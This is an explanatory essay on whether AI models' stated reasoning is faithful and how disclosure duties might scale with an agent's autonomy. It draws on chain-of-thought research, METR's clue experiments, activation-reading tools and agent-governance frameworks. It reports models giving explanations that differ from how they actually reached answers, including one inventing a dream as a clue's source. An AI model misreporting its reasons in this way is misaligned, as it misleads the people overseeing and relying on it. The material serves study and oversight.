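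A model's written reasoning can also contain mistakes that its final answer does not. In one example, a model calculates the longest side of a right-angled triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then adds 13 to the other two sides without comment. It gets the perimeter right, but that result doesn't follow from the written steps.

Researchers who traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku found, in their best-known example, that it added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. It gave this explanation after answering, so the example is stronger evidence against relying on a model's reply to "why did you do that?" than against relying on what it wrote beforehand.

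*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found that unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, though at fairly low rates. On hard maths problems, models sometimes made an illogical leap and still reached the right answer. When the researchers asked the same models, in separate sessions, to look for illogical steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 solutions with a confirmed leap. The researchers suggest that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also flagged 40 of the other 56 solutions, so it may just have been inclined to flag steps as illogical.

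METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agrees that nobody should take reasoning text at face value but thinks it can still be very informative. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) compares the text to a scratchpad. If a model needs to write out steps to solve a problem, those steps will usually appear there. A model can use a remark about what a professor thinks without writing anything down, so it's not surprising that models often don't mention it.

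To test this, METR made the hints harder. It chose maths problems that a model had got wrong ten times out of ten and required a whole number as the answer, so that the model couldn't succeed by guessing. It then gave the model one of 131 clues. One clue was an email exchange that contained a riddle about a donkey eating pasta and an instruction to add 4 to the solution. METR also estimated how likely each model was to work out each clue without writing anything.

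Some clues were too complex for the models to use without writing out their reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue. Another AI model, which saw the reasoning text but not the clue, identified 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used a clue. It wrongly flagged about 4% of genuine solutions.

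These results are impressive, but they depend on a lenient standard. In one of METR's examples, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This passes because the model shows every step, even though it invented where the steps came from. The standard suits a developer who wants to know what a model is working out, but a saver may care more about the source. "I compared the accounts on a list" means something different if the list came from a bank that pays commission.

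The detector's task was also easier than a saver's would be. If a model gives the answer to a very hard maths problem without a proper derivation, the gap is obvious. An explanation for choosing a particular savings account rarely has such a gap, because there are nearly always several respectable reasons for choosing any of them.

The models METR tested date from 2025, and they ignored the clues so often that METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get them to use the clues. A newer model may solve the pasta riddle without writing anything, and METR's argument would then not cover it. The argument therefore applies to fewer tasks as models improve. For the savings assistant, it probably works better for a year's plan of transfers and notice periods than for a choice between two interest rates, which the saver can check without help.

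### Reading a model's internal activity

If models write down less of their reasoning, researchers can try to read it from their activations, the long lists of numbers a model produces as it processes text. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate some of these into English, and also describes an internal "workspace" holding thoughts that never appear in the model's output.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes one such tool, in which one model turns a set of activations into an English description and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The score measures how close the rebuilt activations are to the originals, with 1 being a perfect match. The tools for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

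A high score doesn't prove that the description is true, because the test compares numbers and doesn't check the description's claims. Before the main training, both models learn from summaries of the text that came before each set of activations. A description such as "the assistant is weighing the penalty against the rate" might therefore be a good guess based on the conversation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) raises the related concern that a description may reflect the translating model's own processing rather than that of the model under study.

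A better test is whether a tool can find something that appears nowhere in the conversation. "Activation oracles", which answer questions about another model's activations, have recovered secret information that researchers trained into a model. An auditor might hope to detect a trained preference for one bank in the same way, even if it appeared in neither the prompt nor the log.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an activation oracle's answer gives no sign of how certain it is. One partial remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep an answer only if the oracle gives it most of the time. This should remove some random errors, but an oracle with a consistent bias could give the same wrong answer every time.

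Another Anthropic tool, the Jacobian lens, picks out individual concepts instead of writing descriptions. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report a version that more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning, partly because it discards data that produced poor readings. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely. In December 2026, Lindsey announced a shift towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is the concern that reading models' answers and written reasoning will catch fewer problems in future, so improving, evaluating and using tools that inspect activations directly is more urgent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar shift towards practical work that Google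 DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

A court or regulator should be cautious about relying on such tools. European law requires a credit bureau to explain the procedure it "actually applied", and a translated activation can't yet prove which procedure a model applied. It could still suggest what to test. If it mentioned a bank's commission, an auditor could rerun the decision without the commission and see what changed. These tools also require access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model from a developer usually doesn't have. The developer would have to run the tools itself or give an auditor access.

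### Human experts also invent reasons

People can't reliably report their own reasoning either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

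Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by drawing on general beliefs about why people choose things, not by observing their own mental processes. Observers who hadn't made the choice tended to suggest the same reasons. Claude seems to have done something similar when it explained how it added 36 and 59, since it described the method anyone would expect.

The shoppers weren't experts, and a loan officer who applies written criteria may be better at explaining why an application was refused. But experienced surgeons and fund managers also rely on judgements that are hard to put into words, so it would be unfair to reject AI delegates merely because they can't report their reasoning perfectly.

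A professional who invents a reason can lose a licence or a job, but a model can't, so the penalty has to fall on the company. Researchers can also test a model far more thoroughly than a person. A bank can run the same loan file through its software 1,000 times, changing one detail each time, without earlier runs affecting later ones. It can't do that with a loan officer, who would remember the file, so it has less excuse for not knowing what influences the software's decisions.

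### What a user can check

Each form of disclosure contains some claims that people can check against the world and others that rest on the model's word.

| Disclosure | What people can check | What rests on the model's word |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The limits the saver approved, and whether other software enforces them | That the model interpreted them as the saver meant |
| Prior reasons | The rate, the penalty and the date the saver needs the money | That these facts led to the recommendation |
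| Notice | Whether the event happened | That nothing else deserved a notice |
| Account | The transfers and the interest earned | Why the assistant made each transfer |
| Record | Inputs, actions and confirmations from other systems | Any reasons the model wrote in the log |

A stated reason that isn't the real one does the least harm when the assistant gives it before acting. If the assistant recommends a one-year account "because you won't need the money until next year", the saver can point out that the roofer needs paying in April. That correction is useful even if the assistant really chose the account for its place in the search results. The same explanation given after the transfer still alerts the saver to the mistake. But if the saver is deciding whether to trust the assistant with the next decision, a false reason could lead them to fix the wrong thing, such as updating their plans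 in the app when the real fault was in the search.

Copying the reasoning text a model wrote at the time into the record is more useful than relying on an explanation written after a complaint, but the text may still not give the model's real reasons.

A company can test a stated reason by changing the fact behind it. In the example of the one-year account, it could run the decision again with the roofer's bill due in April. If the assistant still chose the one-year account, the saver's plans probably hadn't influenced the choice. Barez and colleagues suggest a similar test for reasoning text, removing or rewording a step to see whether the answer changes.

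Such tests can mislead when either of two reasons would have been enough. If an account pays the best rate and also comes first in the search results, the assistant might choose it for either reason, and changing only one would not change the choice. The company would need to change each separately and then both together, and repeat every version several times, because a model can give different answers to the same question. That would be excessive for every decision about £100 of interest, but a provider could test a sample of decisions chosen by an auditor.

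## Proposals that tie disclosure to autonomy

A company can't test the reasons behind every decision its software makes, so it needs a way to choose which ones to test. Several recent proposals would base disclosure requirements on how much a system is allowed to do. To see how much they differ, suppose a building firm uses an AI agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order and drafts a payment, which the bookkeeper approves or rejects. After six months, the firm lets the agent pay invoices of up to £500 without approval, but the bookkeeper still approves larger ones. The firm is the principal throughout, and a supplier who gets paid late is an affected person.

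### Permission to pay

Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, argues that a good record shows only what a system can do, and that the organisation must decide separately what the system is authorised to do. On this view, an agent that has drafted 3,000 payments correctly still needs separate authorisation to make them. AI often handles one step of a job well and the next, similar-looking step badly. Matching an invoice to an order, for instance, takes a different skill from spotting a forged invoice.

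The firm would record its decision in a "delegation contract", which is an internal document and not a legal agreement. It lists what the agent may and may not do, the evidence it needs before acting, the events that oblige it to stop and ask (escalation triggers) and who can suspend it. It also puts the agent in one of three tiers:

- *Tier 1, advisory:* the agent drafts or recommends, and a person acts.
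- *Tier 2, conditional automation:* the agent takes narrowly defined actions, but only if set checks on evidence, confidence and exceptions succeed.
- *Tier 3, delegated execution:* the agent completes a defined class of routine actions without prior approval, within limits and under monitoring.

The invoice agent starts in tier 1. Letting it pay invoices of up to £500 would move it to tier 2 or 3. Neither tier requires anyone to approve routine actions, but tier 2 suits payments better because each payment has to pass its own checks. The firm might require a matching order, a delivery note and bank details it already has on file. If anything is missing or contradictory, the invoice goes to the bookkeeper.

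Two managers sign the contract at every tier. From tier 2 up, a technical reviewer and a risk or legal reviewer must also sign. Holmström wants the firm to review the contract whenever the model or prompt changes, an incident occurs, or staff start to overrule the agent more or less often. But everyone who signs works for the firm, and in a firm of six people, one person might sign for all four roles. If a manager skips the contract, outsiders may never find out.

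Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates. To get one, a developer would submit its agent with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate, which other developers and their AI agents could then read. In one suggested test, the agent attempts a task alone, and then a standby user gives it more and more help until it succeeds.

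The invoice agent's certificate might show the same level before and after the change. At level 4 on Feng's scale, the user approves consequential actions and can specify beforehand which ones need approval. That describes both an agent that drafts every payment and one that pays £480 by itself but asks before paying £5,000. The firm would still need a new certificate under the renewal rule, because each certificate covers a particular set of tools and the agent now has a tool that sends money.

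Tomašev and colleagues would base permissions partly on an agent's past performance. Less trusted agents would face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions, while those with a good reputation would work with little intervention. Monitoring would decrease as autonomy increases, because both depend on trust. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could build a reputation by accepting only easy tasks. Similarly, 3,000 correct payments to the same four builders' merchants are weak evidence that an agent will correctly handle an invoice from a stranger.

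### Getting the money back

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, use two scales. One measures autonomy and adapts Feng's five levels. The other measures what a system can see and change, which they call "agency" in a sense unrelated to agency law.

| Level of agency | What the system can do | Example with invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work only with text it receives | Summarise an invoice |
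| 2 | Use safe local tools | Check that the tax adds up |
| 3 | Read outside sources | Look up the supplier in a public register |
| 4 | Make changes that are cheap to undo | Draft a payment |
| 5 | Make changes that are costly to undo | Send the money |

A payment is at level 5 whoever authorises it, because the bookkeeper's approval doesn't make money easier to recover from a fraudster. When the firm lets the agent pay small invoices, the agent's agency and autonomy both rise from level 4 to level 5 for those invoices. Safin and Balta consider this combination the hardest to deploy. They argue that a system with more autonomy should generally have less agency, because people have fewer chances to correct it.

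The firm could reduce the agent's agency by "fencing" the payment tool, so that it rejects any payment over £500 whatever the model requests. It should also cap the daily total, or a fraudster who learns of the limit could send ten invoices for £480. Another option is "write staging", in which the agent queues payments until someone releases them. If the bookkeeper has to release each one separately, the firm gains very little. Releasing them in a daily batch would save time, but the bookkeeper might check them less carefully.

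Singapore's guidance is ambiguous about the £500 allowance. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a framework for AI agents in January 2026 and revised it in May. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) found no other formal framework devoted to such systems. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), lists "making payments" among the irreversible actions for which organisations should consider requiring human approval. Elsewhere, IMDA describes an agent that needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment "above a predefined amount". The agent could make a £480 payment without approval under the second passage, but perhaps not under the first.

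Tomašev and colleagues ask for explicit confirmation before any irreversible or high-consequence action, and for minimum checks on financial transactions that nobody can skip to save time or money. They would let trivial tasks bypass most of their scheme. Holmström puts irreversible financial actions in the most serious category, where a delegation contract is required but not enough. Read strictly, both proposals would make the firm do more than set a spending limit.

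Whether a mistake is reversible can also depend on who receives the payment. If the agent pays a regular timber merchant twice, the merchant can deduct £480 from the next bill. If it pays a fraudster who has copied the merchant's invoice and changed the bank details, the money is probably gone. A £500 limit restricts the size of the loss but doesn't distinguish these cases. A rule that the bookkeeper must check every new bank account would distinguish them, and it fits both Holmström's escalation triggers and IMDA's advice to seek approval for unusual behaviour.

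### What the bookkeeper gets to read

A system can gain autonomy without changing how much it explains. Safin and Balta describe a public body that uses AI to send incoming documents to the right department. One model summarises each document and another writes a justification for the choice of department. The designers considered having an expert read both before the system sent anything, but dropped that step as the system's accuracy improved. Now an expert sees only cases where the system has low confidence. The system still writes a justification for every document, but most are now kept as a record instead of being read by an expert before the document is sent.

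These justifications may not be faithful, because the model that writes them didn't make the classification and is given only the summary and the classifier's output. For invoices, the evidence Holmström asks for would be more reliable, since ordinary software can confirm that an order exists and that the bank details match.

For payments that need approval, IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, not long logs. "New supplier, £4,200, no delivery note" would show the bookkeeper what to check. For high-risk actions, the organisation can also require the approver to write a justification, which is a good way to slow down someone who approves everything, though people can learn to paste in the same sentence. IMDA also suggests tracking how quickly approvers respond and how often they reject or change a request.

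Of these proposals, a scheme that the Singapore-based software company Dayos made for itself comes closest to a set of explanation duties for each level of autonomy. IMDA includes it as a case study. Dayos uses an AI agent for its internal IT requests, and it scored each type of request on how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step.

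| Tier | Examples | What the agent does | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (60% of requests) | Password resets, access requests | Acts without an engineer, adjusting if the user objects | Logs its reasoning and a confidence score, and a reviewer audits a sample |
| 2 (30%) | Failed connections between systems | Proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve | Gives the engineer a written diagnosis first |
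| 3 (10%) | Security changes | Nothing | None, because people do the work |

The agent has the most autonomy in tier 1, where it does not have to explain itself to engineers before acting. In tier 2 it only advises, but must explain itself before anything happens. This is the opposite of requiring more disclosure as autonomy grows, and it makes sense because mistakes in tier 2 are more serious.

The case study reports that Dayos saved $121,000 a year in software licences but gives no error rates. Dayos also calls tier 1 requests fully reversible, which seems optimistic. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can change it again, but the impostor will still know whatever they read. Under the same three questions, £480 invoice payments might well fall in tier 2, and the bookkeeper would have to keep approving them.

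An explanation may also be read by another AI system. If the invoice agent hires a second agent to check a supplier's bank details, Tomašev and colleagues would have the second agent send back signed proof of its work, while the first remained answerable for the result. At certain points in a long chain of delegation, they would require an agent either to accept full liability for everything further down or to stop and ask the human principal for new authority. In practice, a company would have to bear any liability the agent accepted.

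### One ladder or several

The proposals also differ in what they adjust, who learns about it and who can insist on it.

| Proposal | What it scales | What triggers the next step | Who gets the information | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation contract | Authority, evidence and sign-offs | A decision to grant more authority, based on results in that job | Managers, staff and auditors | The firm |
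| Two scales | Human involvement and the power to change things | The designers' view of reliability, reversibility and legal limits | Reviewers and auditors | The designers, partly through software |
| Autonomy certificate | The maximum level of autonomy | Evidence that satisfies the certifying body | Other developers, auditors and AI agents | The certifying body, by refusing a certificate |
| Singapore's framework | Limits, approvals and monitoring | The likelihood and severity of harm | Approvers, users and auditors | The firm |
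| Google DeepMind's paper | Permissions and monitoring | Features of the task and trust in the agent | Whoever delegated the task | Contracts and software, with mandatory checks for some tasks |

Singapore's framework has no penalties of its own. The digital ministry's launch announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents the framework's measures as recommendations.

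Only the certificate uses a single ladder of autonomy, which can require more disclosure where less is at stake. The invoice agent also files each paid invoice under a category, such as timber or tools, without asking anyone, and recommends paying a £12,000 non-refundable deposit to a new window supplier, a payment the bookkeeper will approve or reject. A single ladder would require more disclosure about the filing because the agent does it alone. But if the agent files 400 invoices a month, gets one in 20 wrong and each takes a minute to correct, fixing its mistakes takes 20 minutes a month. Even a 2% chance of losing the deposit is an expected loss of £240.

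The bookkeeper therefore needs to know a lot about the deposit, including whether the supplier is genuine and what happens if the windows never arrive. A monthly total for each category and an occasional check would be enough for the filing. Autonomy still matters when the action stays the same, because a £480 payment is riskier if nobody looks at it first. IMDA accounts for this by saying that autonomy makes a mistake more likely and that reversibility affects how much harm it does.

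Simple levels are at least easier to enforce. Tomašev and colleagues list 11 characteristics of a task, from its cost to how subjective it is. Two honest managers could score the same invoice differently, and a firm could skew its answers on any of the 11 to reduce its paperwork. An inspector could more easily check whether a person had approved the payment.

The agent formally stays at level 4 even if the bookkeeper approves every payment without checking it. Feng and colleagues accept that an agent that needs only a simple approval can be about as risky as one that acts alone. Facts about the action are often easier to verify than the quality of the approval. The firm's bank statements show how much money left, when, and whether the firm had paid that account before.

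A scheme can also use simple levels that aren't based on autonomy alone. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, sorts its AI agents into five levels according to their permissions, the data they use and how much people oversee them. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at the top may need further review and testing. The EU's AI Act similarly ties human oversight to risk and context as well as autonomy.

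For each type of action, the building firm could ask only whether a mistake would be expensive to undo and whether a competent person will check the action first. If a mistake would be expensive to undo, the bookkeeper should get reasons beforehand, whether the agent is advising or acting. If it would be cheap, a record and occasional checks are enough. The firm would be tempted to call everything cheap to undo, so a regulator or insurer could publish a list of actions that always count as expensive, such as paying a new account. Mills would likewise put stronger controls on high-value actions.

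Technology can enforce some of these limits. In another of IMDA's case studies, the data privacy company Terminal 3 uses an AI agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside the agent's authority and logs the attempt. The building firm could use a similar system to stop its agent from paying more than £500. But the hardware couldn't check whether the bookkeeper had good reasons to approve the £12,000 deposit, so an auditor would still have to read some of the bookkeeper's reasons.
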